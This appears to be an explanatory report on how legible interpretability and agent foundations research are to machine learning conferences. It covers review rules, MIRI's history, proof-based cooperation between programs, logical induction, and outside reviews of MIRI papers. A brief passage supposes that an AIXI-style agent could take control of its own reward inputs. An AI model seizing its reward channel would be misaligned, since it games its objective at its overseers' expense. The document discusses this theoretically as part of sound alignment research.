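# How readable alignment subfields are to machine learning academia, and what each requires of newcomers: interpretability and agent foundations compared

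## Legibility, prerequisites and the subfields compared

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people want them to pursue. Some of its branches are a familiar part of machine learning academia, meaning the university and industry researchers who publish at, and review for, a handful of large conferences, while others hardly appear there. By one count, three of these conferences accepted 657 papers on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations from 2019 to mid-2026. Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained model computes and why it gives its outputs. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agency, reasoning and good decisions are. The gap may exist because few people write agent foundations papers, because those who do send them elsewhere, or because reviewers cannot follow the papers and reject them.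 The last possibility concerns legibility, which is how well outsiders with a given training can understand a piece of research, judge its quality and build on it.

### A sample question from each subfield

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. (Researchers now use the word for existing systems as well.) One of their questions starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If a computer program plays against an exact copy of itself, standard causal reasoning holds the copy's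 move fixed, since neither program can physically affect the other. It recommends defecting, which earns 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. But identical deterministic programs make identical moves, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each and 1 each, and cooperating is better. The question is what general rule of reasoning gets this right. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it is also hard to say what counts as a copy, since the other program might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or do the same thing only 98% of the time.

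Interpretability starts from a trained model. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses the example of a language model that can predict "B" after the sequence "ABABA". Part of the explanation involves attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Some heads search for a previous "A", and other heads work with them to attend to whatever followed it. A researcher can test this account by changing the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input, and checking whether the prediction changes. Mechanistic interpretability is work that looks in weights and activations for the algorithms a network runs. The account of "ABABA" is still incomplete because it doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern in the first place.

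Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. Suppose a model guards a vault, and a thief has fixed a photograph of the full vault in front of the camera. The model has detected the theft through other sensors, but the people who grade its answers see only the camera picture. The problem is how to train the model to report the theft when an answer that merely describes the picture earns the same grade. ELK is close to work in both subfields. Searching the model's activations for the missing knowledge would be interpretability. Soares and Fallenstein pose a related problem in the abstract, which is how to pursue a goal such as "more diamond" by finding the diamond in a world model that does not come with atoms marked in it.

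### How a machine learning conference decides

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers and often have at least the prestige of journals. The three conferences in the count above are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors, accepted 26.6% of the submissions, and had 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs. Area chairs recruit and manage reviewers, lead the discussion of each paper and recommend a decision to more senior chairs.

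Authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names during review. Reviewers first bid on papers they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids to assign papers. Reviewers who feel unqualified for a paper should tell the area chair right away, according to the NeurIPS handbook (2026). About three reviewers read each paper in full, and the authors can reply to the reviews before the chairs decide.

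Past authors do this reviewing. ICML asks reviewers for research experience equivalent to that of a second-year graduate student in machine learning or a related field, plus at least two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author in related venues. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the program chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, also expect each submission to have a qualified author nominated as a reviewer. In its guidelines for 2027, ICLR treats one accepted paper at a listed venue as enough. The list covers machine learning, language processing, computer vision, general AI and robotics, and contains no journal of logic or philosophy. A logician who had published only in such journals could therefore be an author on only one ICLR submission, unless a co-author on the others met the requirement. In a post explaining the rule, the ICLR organisers concede that it may constrain established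 interdisciplinary researchers who have published outside the list.

ICML reviewers rate a paper's soundness, presentation, significance and originality, each from 1 to 4, then give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. ICML's grounds for a "reject" include technical flaws, weak evaluation and inadequate reproducibility. For most papers, evaluation means experiments. Researchers run their method on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) and compare its score with those of baselines (simpler or existing methods that it ought to beat). NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* gives examples of concerns that authors would have to resolve before acceptance: a potentially incorrect proof, an important missing baseline, or a failure to place the work in context.

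NeurIPS (2026) now has authors choose a contribution type. One type, Theory, is for papers whose main contribution is analysis and proof, and NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise these papers for lacking experiments. Reviewers should examine the core arguments closely enough to trust them, but need not verify every line. They may also credit a new mathematical framework or definition as a contribution in its own right. In principle, these rules leave plenty of room for agent foundations.

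This process produces noisy decisions. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) describes two experiments, from 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS sent a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. A single rejection is therefore poor evidence that a subfield is illegible. Counts over many papers and several years are better evidence because much of the luck averages out, but they still combine reviewers' judgments with authors' choices about where to submit.

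A main-conference paper has passed this full review and appears in the proceedings. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the conference, with lighter review, and a workshop paper often does not count as a publication. NeurIPS tells its reviewers that workshop ideas may be only partially supported or still in progress. ICLR encourages workshops to take tiny or short papers on late-breaking work that would benefit from feedback. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026 invited work at any stage, including papers that the main conference had already accepted (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). Authors can also submit a paper from a non-archival workshop, one without formal proceedings, to NeurIPS afterwards. Adding workshop papers to main-conference papers will therefore count some work twice.

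### Three parts of legibility

Legibility is too broad to check directly. It helps to look separately for shared objects of study, shared standards of proof, and enough qualified reviewers, because each leaves different evidence.

Interpretability shares an object of study with mainstream machine learning, the trained network. Reviewers train networks themselves and can often load the same model that a paper examines. Conference topic lists are weak evidence that interpretability is closer to the field's usual subjects than agent foundations is. ICLR's topics for 2027 include "visualization or interpretation of learned representations", mention logic only under systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and do not name decision theory. But NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* has no separate heading for interpretability, and NeurIPS accepts interpretability papers anyway. Agent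 foundations is also partly familiar to machine learning researchers. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a formal model that any researcher in reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward) would recognise, in which an agent receives inputs, chooses outputs and tries to maximise a reward. The difficulty they raise begins when the agent is part of the environment and the line between the two disappears. Many machine learning readers probably stop following at that point. Earlier papers can show whether outsiders were studying the same thing before the subfield existed.

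Standards of proof concern what would convince a reader. Soares and Fallenstein hold that extensive testing, combined with an intuition that the system will keep working outside the tests, is not enough for systems that could do catastrophic damage. They want a formal understanding of why a system should behave well. A reviewer who expects a benchmark score will not find one in a paper on that question. The Theory rules at NeurIPS remove this obstacle for finished theorems, but they help less at the earlier stage, when researchers are still arguing about which definition of "copy" or "good decision" to prove theorems about. A reviewer can check whether a proof follows from its assumptions, but has to judge whether those assumptions capture the intended idea. NeurIPS tells reviewers to weigh assumptions partly against the norms of the existing literature, and a reviewer may never have read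 the literature on agent foundations. Evidence on standards of proof comes from the reasons that reviewers and other outside readers give for praising or dismissing work.

A subfield also needs enough people to judge its papers. Reviewers are scarce even for ordinary machine learning: NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, as Arbuzov and colleagues report, and at ICLR 2026 about a fifth of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. In a small subfield, the reviewers who can recognise a good paper also come from its own accepted authors, so a subfield with few accepted papers has few such reviewers. Its papers still get reviews, but on ICML's confidence scale a reviewer can enter a 1, for an educated guess about a submission that is outside their area or hard to understand, and that review's score gives the chair little information.

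A subfield can study a subject reviewers know without offering evidence they accept, or the reverse. An informal essay on the inner workings of a language model is about a subject every reviewer knows, but it offers little that they accept as proof. A correct theorem about how an idealised reasoner could trust itself meets the standard for proofs, but perhaps only a handful of reviewers could tell whether it is new.

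Legibility depends on the reader, and logicians could follow agent foundations more easily than machine learning researchers. One of its topics is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but take too much computation to deduce. For example, a person may know exactly how a complicated machine is built and still be unable to work out where a ball dropped into it will come out. One way to study this is to assign probabilities to sentences of formal logic, an approach that Soares and Fallenstein trace back to papers by Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964. They also discuss an agent that wants to trust a smarter successor on the grounds that both reason alike and its own reasoning is sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes this difficult, because a consistent formal system of sufficient strength cannot prove its own consistency.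 Logicians learn this theorem as students, while a machine learning researcher can have a long career without needing it. The same logicians might not know basic interpretability terms such as "attention head".

Readers within machine learning academia also differ from one another. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that both try to explain language models, one rooted in natural language processing and the other in AI safety. They find four meanings of "mechanistic" in use, one of which identifies the community a paper came from, whatever its methods. If people who study the same models with overlapping tools can misread each other's labels, any statement about what "the field" can follow is an average over quite different readers.

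### Prerequisites and the talent pool

A subfield's entry prerequisites are the knowledge, tools and research experience a person needs before contributing to it. Following a paper requires less of these than writing one. The prerequisites help determine the subfield's talent pool, meaning the people able to enter it. This pool is easy to misestimate because "able to enter" has at least three meanings.

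People who are ready now could start useful work without further study. The 76,159 authors at ICML 2026 are only a rough hint of how many people already do some machine learning research. The figure includes minor co-authors, first-time submitters and many specialists whose skills have little to do with explaining a network. It is a poor starting point for estimating how many people are ready for agent foundations, since many of those authors have no training in logic or decision theory, and some of the best-prepared people have never sent a paper to ICML.

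Others would be ready after training. An estimate of their number means little without a specified training time, because far fewer people may be ready after three months of study than after three years.

A well-prepared person may still not want to do the work. They may find the problems dull or misguided, want a higher salary, or have an adviser who disapproves. ICLR's organisers note that institutions use peer review when they hand out jobs, tenure, grants and computing resources, so a student whose work can appear only on a blog is at a disadvantage to one with conference papers. Poor legibility can therefore reduce the number of people willing to enter a subfield, even when many have the skills. If, hypothetically, 10,000 people could do the work and one in a hundred wanted to, the subfield would have 100 candidates, and it would still need money and mentors for them.

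Neither legibility nor the size of the pool measures how much a subfield reduces risk from AI. ICLR's organisers call judgments of significance "entirely subjective" and say that a community's collective taste in problems defines significance. An interpretability paper can satisfy that taste with a new and well-tested finding that has no bearing on dangerous systems. Low visibility is equally weak evidence that a subfield does little to reduce risk, and for agent foundations it was partly deliberate. Soares and Fallenstein limited their agenda to "uncrowded" problems that ordinary AI research might not solve. They considered program verification, the use of proofs to show that software does what it should, crucial for highly reliable programs, but left it out mainly because an active community was already working on it.

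## Agent foundations grows out of logic and decision theory, 2000 to 2016

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In its first years it hoped to design a superhuman AI itself. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists its output from this period as design documents by co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, including "Coding a Transhuman AI" and "Creating Friendly AI", and a project to create Flare, a programming language for building such an AI.

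The mathematics came later. In MIRI's list of its own publications, the entries up to 2012 are mostly essays, forecasts and papers for conferences on general AI or on computing and philosophy. Those for 2013 include "Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined" and "An Infinitely Descending Sequence of Sound Theories Each Proving the Next Consistent". Most people who train neural networks could not guess what these papers are about, though a logician could. The title of a 2013 draft by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle", connects the two periods. An AI that rewrites its own code needs some reason to believe that the new version will still pursue the same goals. MIRI's researchers modelled that reason as a formal proof, so they had to deal with old theorems about what formal systems can prove about themselves.

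Soares and Fallenstein's agenda of December 2014, originally titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", gathered this work into one plan. MIRI renamed it in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda on advanced machine learning systems, according to MIRI's *Revisions* page. The second agenda ended when two of its authors, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, left MIRI, according to Issawiki's page *Agent foundations*. The first agenda covers "highly reliable agent designs", tolerance of programmers' errors, and ways of specifying values. MIRI seems to have worked mostly on reliable designs, and some people may use "agent foundations" for those alone.

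### The case for starting with theory

Soares and Fallenstein open their section on reliable designs with a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search program had to make an oscillator. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expect a smarter-than-human system to find much stranger solutions, so they want designers to know exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve.

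Soares and Fallenstein wanted an idealised model of general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave for chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere machine could play chess because, unlike the steps of a calculation, a move does not follow necessarily from the position before it. In 1950, Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer could search the whole tree, but the idealised player made clear what a practical chess program was meant to approximate.

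Soares and Fallenstein distinguish understanding the abstract problem from understanding why a given practical system solves it. The second had to wait until smarter-than-human systems existed, so they worked on the first. They therefore sought definitions and theorems, and would have sought the same ones whether such systems were ten years away or a hundred. They concede that practice has often come before theory, but argue that this order is too dangerous where mistakes can kill people. Their approach is also risky, because theorists with no system to examine may define the wrong problem.

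### Four problems and the literature behind them

The first problem is to build realistic world-models. Ray Solomonoff described an idealised predictor in 1964. It receives a stream of bits, considers every computer program that could be producing the stream, and gives more weight to shorter programs. It discards any program that predicts a wrong bit. Marcus Hutter extended the idea in 2000 with AIXI, an idealised agent that also acts on its environment and tries to maximise a reward. No real computer could run either, but they specify exactly which worlds are possible, how likely each one is, and how to score the learner.

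The answers assume the learner is outside the world and connected to it only by a channel for bits. For an agent that is part of its environment, Soares and Fallenstein ask which possible worlds contain a given algorithm, and what it means for one of those worlds to be simpler than another. They also object to AIXI's scoring, because an agent that maximises a reward computed from its inputs does very well if it takes control of those inputs, whatever happens in the rest of the world.

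Another difficulty arises when the environment contains a second agent of the same kind. If each predicts the other by simulating it in full, neither simulation ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) approached this with an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Agents with access to it can treat one another as ordinary parts of the environment, and they play a Nash equilibrium when they interact, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

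The second problem came from decision theory. Philosophers had argued for decades about Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory, the standard reasoning that recommends defecting against a copy, also recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already inside. Yet people who take only the closed box nearly always leave richer. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is also a Newcomb problem, because each player's choice can be evidence of the other's without causing it.

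Soares and Fallenstein restate the puzzle for computer programs. A deterministic program will take exactly one action in a given situation. To decide which action is best, it has to work out what would happen if it took each of the others, which means supposing that a fixed calculation has a result it does not have. They call such a supposition a logical counterfactual and know of no satisfactory theory of it. They cite Wei Dai's updateless decision theory as a promising start.

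On its third problem, logical uncertainty, the agenda builds on the work of Łoś and Gaifman. The standard approach spreads probability over complete and consistent theories, each of which settles every sentence of a formal language as true or false. No limited reasoner can tell which of these theories are consistent, but it can work with any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far and discard it if a contradiction turns up. The reasoner still needs starting probabilities. Hutter and three co-authors defined an attractive set of these in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the same year that no computer program can even approximate it.

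The fourth problem, Vingean reflection, is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict a mind smarter than one's own. If an AI could work out every action of its successor in advance, the successor would not be smarter. The AI must therefore trust its successor on general grounds, without foreseeing each action. Soares and Fallenstein study the case where those grounds are a formal proof, since engineers already use formal methods for software that must not fail, such as autopilots.

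Suppose the AI and its successor both reason in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Write □X for "there is a proof of X in PA". To trust whatever its successor proves, the first AI would like to prove □X → X, that X is true if it has a proof, for every sentence X. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves □X → X only when it also proves X. If PA is consistent, it does not prove every sentence, so the first AI cannot prove □X → X for every X. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which X is a contradiction.

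### Two programs that cooperate by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) put Löb's theorem to a more welcome use, showing how two different programs can cooperate in a single round of the game. LaVictoire's post announcing the paper on the forum LessWrong, under the same title, traces it to a MIRI workshop in April 2013 and to earlier discussions of decision theory on the forum.

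In their version of the game, each player is a program that can read the other's source code before it moves. Economists and computer scientists had studied this setting since the 1980s. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, and Moshe Tennenholtz later developed the idea into a theory of "program equilibrium". Such a program can't be exploited, but two of them will defect against each other if their code differs even slightly. Simulating the opponent doesn't help, because an opponent that simulates back creates an endless loop.

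Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is a proof and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the rule.

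Let A stand for "program 1 cooperates with program 2" and B for "program 2 cooperates with program 1". Program 1 cooperates exactly when PA proves B, so A ↔ □B. Likewise, B ↔ □A. Let C = A ∧ B, the statement that both cooperate.

1. Suppose □C, meaning that PA has a proof of A ∧ B.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can add one line to get a proof of A, or one line to get a proof of B. So □A and □B both hold.
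3. □B makes program 1 cooperate, which gives A. □A makes program 2 cooperate, which gives B. Together these are C.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish □C → C. They rely only on the two programs' rules and on elementary facts about proofs, so PA itself can prove □C → C.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

PA therefore contains a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program finds the proof it is searching for and cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this, in an unpublished draft.

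Step 5 can look like a trick, because □C → C means only that the programs cooperate if there is a proof that they will. The proof of Löb's theorem shows how PA gets from there to C. Gödel's method for writing self-referring sentences gives a sentence L that PA can prove equivalent to □L → C, or "if this sentence has a proof, then C". If L has a proof, PA can also prove □L, since checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, and from L and □L it can prove C. So □L → □C. PA also proves □C → C, so it can prove □L → C. This is equivalent to L, so PA has proved L. PA can therefore prove □L as well, and C follows.

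By the same reasoning, two programs would both defect if each were written to defect when it finds a proof that the other defects, and to cooperate otherwise. FairBots cooperate because they act on a proof of cooperation. Unlike the identical-code programs, they can cooperate when written in different programming languages, or even when they use somewhat different formal systems.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues compare such opponents to a cold virus, which could become more harmful and does not, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. Their improved program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. To prove this about FairBot, the second search has to use PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects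 against the constant defector because PA has no proof that the defector will cooperate. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates, and PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency.

No program does best against every opponent, since someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues also call their setting artificial, mainly because it assumes that programs can exchange source code with perfect reliability, and they take the theorems to show that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. A version that could run on a real computer would have to stop after checking all proofs up to some length. In *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, Critch (2019) proved versions of Löb's theorem and of the cooperation result for reasoners with such limits.

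Someone who has taken a first course in mathematical logic can check the five steps in a few minutes. They need to know what Peano arithmetic (PA) is, how a sentence about numbers can encode a statement about proofs, and how to distinguish "C is true", "PA proves C" and "PA proves that PA proves C" for a statement C. Later parts of the paper use the modal logic of provability and its Kripke semantics, a way of checking formulas against chains of possible worlds. Few machine learning students need any of this for their degrees, so MIRI's reading list for newcomers had to cover logic.

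The paper contains no trained model, dataset or baseline. The closest thing to an experiment is a computer program that two of the authors wrote to check the results. The argument has nevertheless reached people who work on learning systems. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem. This is only one example, and it came more than a decade later, but it suggests that readers who have a use for the result can follow the logic.

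### A market in sentences

MIRI's most ambitious result of the period concerns logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from the confidence that mathematicians have in unproved conjectures, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of confidence. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Because this is a mathematical truth, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who has not calculated the digit would do better to give 7 a probability of about 10%.

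Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% becomes a price of 50 cents. The reasoner posts new prices every day and has to buy and sell at those prices, while a slow process of deduction adds proved theorems to a public list. Traders are programs that place orders based on the prices so far. A trader may run for longer each day, but its running time on day n must stay within some polynomial in n, which is a common definition of efficient computation.

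Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 by then. By day 100 it has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader can exploit the market.

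The definition has to cover sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market paying out only on proof would predict only which sentences are provable. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares in every assignment of truth values that fits the theorems listed so far, under the simple rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader might buy ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. If a theorem then establishes that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if no one can ever find out which one is true.

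A reasoner must notice patterns to meet the criterion. Imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. Running the program proves each single case, but the runs take longer and longer. A trader who spots the pattern can buy shares in "the output for this input is 0, 1 or 2" whenever they are cheap, and wait for the runs to finish. If the reasoner kept selling cheaply, its losses would grow without limit, so a logical inductor eventually gives each new case a probability close to 1 long before its run is over. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

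The main theorem is that a computer program can satisfy the criterion. The difficult cases are sentences that refer to the market, such as "this sentence is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy; otherwise it is false and everyone should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance the market. The definition therefore requires a trader's orders to change continuously with prices, which guarantees a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader and calculates prices that this trader cannot exploit.

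It is harder to settle whether the theorem solves the problem of logical uncertainty than whether its proof is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution. They list 17 properties that a good reasoner should have, according to earlier writers or intuition. Their algorithm has the first 12. They designed it only to be computable and to be impossible to exploit in practice, and the other ten properties follow from the criterion. No algorithm could have all 17, because some contradict one another.

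The argument resembles an older one for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. In de Finetti's version, a bookmaker can exploit anyone who doesn't know some logical fact that the bookmaker knows, so only a reasoner who knows every logical fact is safe. The new criterion limits the bookmaker to efficient strategies. A philosopher who knows this tradition can see why the criterion is attractive, but a machine learning reviewer might ask how fast the algorithm runs. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", with guarantees that hold only in the long run.

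### The first venues

Much of this work first appeared in technical reports that MIRI published itself. MIRI issued eight numbered reports in 2014 and eleven in 2015, although a few were about history or strategy. Some of the reports later became conference or journal papers. The table lists the main examples, including results from before 2017 that came out later.

| Work | Where it appeared | Main readers |
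|---|---|---|
| Cooperation by Löb's theorem | Workshop on multi-agent interaction at AAAI 2014, a general AI conference | Researchers on systems of several agents |
| Versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI for agents inside their environment | Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, 2015 | Researchers who aim at general-purpose AI |
| A method for proof-checking software to reason about itself | Interactive Theorem Proving, 2015 | Builders and users of proof-checking software |
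| Reflective oracles | Logic, Rationality, and Interaction (LORI), 2015 | Logicians, and philosophers and game theorists who use logic |
| Agents that learn to predict one another | Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), 2016 | Researchers in machine learning and probabilistic AI |
| Logical induction, short version | Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), 2017 | Computer scientists, economists and philosophers who study knowledge |
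| Löb's theorem with limited resources | *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 | Mathematical logicians |
| "Cheating Death in Damascus", on decision theory | Formal Epistemology Workshop, 2017, then *The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 | Philosophers |

Agent foundations researchers sometimes chose titles that game theorists and philosophers would recognize. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists the workshop version of the cooperation paper under a different title, which began with "Program Equilibrium", the game theorists' term. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) wrote for TARK, uses the philosophers' name for its problem. Other papers at the meeting included "Cheryl's Birthday", named after a well-known logic puzzle, and "Common Knowledge in a Logic of Gossips", according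 to the computer science bibliography dblp (*16th TARK 2017*). An audience for such papers would already be familiar with the idea that ideal reasoners know too much.

Some of the results were too long for conference papers. The full version of *Logical Induction* is more than 120 pages long, and the TARK paper omits all the proofs. Its reviewers could judge whether the idea was interesting and the properties desirable, but they would have had to read the full version to check the theorems. MIRI lists that version only as a preprint. The *Reflective Oracles* paper at LORI is five pages long and also has a longer preprint.

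Journals accept longer papers than conferences do, but they publish more slowly. Critch first posted his paper in February 2016, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it online in April 2019. Ben Levinstein and Soares presented "Cheating Death in Damascus" in March 2017, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published it three years later. A machine learning conference usually decides within a few months, so these journals would probably have been too slow for a student who needed publications soon, even one with a strong result.

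None of the papers that MIRI lists for 2001 to 2016 appeared at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the main machine learning conferences. The closest were two papers at UAI in 2016, one of which, on agents that people can safely interrupt, belongs to the agenda's work on error tolerance. The first NeurIPS paper on the list dates from 2018 and is about inferring people's preferences from imperfect behaviour, which machine learning researchers were already studying. MIRI's researchers could get their work accepted where reviewers knew logic, game theory or philosophy. The list does not record submissions or rejections, so it cannot show whether the three conferences turned agent foundations away.

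## Academics outside the field judge agent foundations, 2016 to 2022

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a funder that had made risks from advanced AI one of its priorities, was deciding how much money to give MIRI. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research hard to assess because it often fell outside every academic subfield and few people clearly had the right background. It therefore asked twelve people to read some of the work and published most of their reviews of the finished papers.

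### Twelve readers and five results

MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months, and quality was not the only criterion. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to see what another hire might contribute, and wanted to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers.

"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is the 2015 paper on proof-checking software that reasons about itself. The other four results concern logical uncertainty. "Inductive Coherence" is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that respect the logical relations between them. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" is about forecasting the results of computations when the answers arrive later and later. "Optimal Predictors" was an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy. The last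 result was logical induction. MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it, after an in-person presentation.

Four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) split the four papers, with two advisers on each. The eight external reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Open Philanthropy had particular trouble finding someone qualified to read the HOL paper, so it settled for one external reviewer. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and then he and his colleagues met the advisers for a day.

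Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) reproduces the plan for the reviews. The external reviewers had to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited powers of deduction. They did not have to consider AI risk. The advisers were to do that and also judge how far each result advanced MIRI's own agenda.

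### What the reviewers could follow

Overall, reviewers of both kinds found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The HOL paper was the one clear exception, and opinions on "Optimal Predictors" were mixed. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the detailed judgments.

The HOL paper describes a partial way around the obstacle that Gödel's and Löb's theorems pose for self-updating software. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tower of systems in which each level can trust the proofs of the level below, but each level requires one more assumption about the existence of very large sets. The external reviewer knew of no earlier working system that allowed such a tower to be arbitrarily deep in a general-purpose logic, and called the paper exceptionally well written. The paper had no case study of software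 that updates itself. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Universities could train a few more each year, but mostly used those resources for more fashionable topics.

Both advisers who read this paper said they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit. One rated it about as promising as other proposals on AI safety. The other found it impressive but rated it less promising than usual, because they expected future AI systems to reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. A specialist's praise for the mathematics therefore did little to show whether the work was useful.

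One external reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" was working on the related problem of making good decisions with limited computation. This reviewer thought the theorems were correct and the writing was clear, but saw no reason why MIRI's chosen properties were the right ones. The algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, and anyone who stops it early probably can't tell how close its current probability is to the final one. The reviewer described the MIRI researchers as "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but was enthusiastic about the general area. The second external reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older methods do not.

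An adviser who read the same paper offered double Q-learning as a better example of research on flawed reasoning. Q-learning, a popular method for training systems by reward, tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Researchers identified this bias, designed a corrected version, and showed that it improved the performance of modern systems. Machine learning researchers usually expect this kind of evidence, which a theorem about what a reasoner will eventually do cannot provide. The adviser also thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the paper's result.

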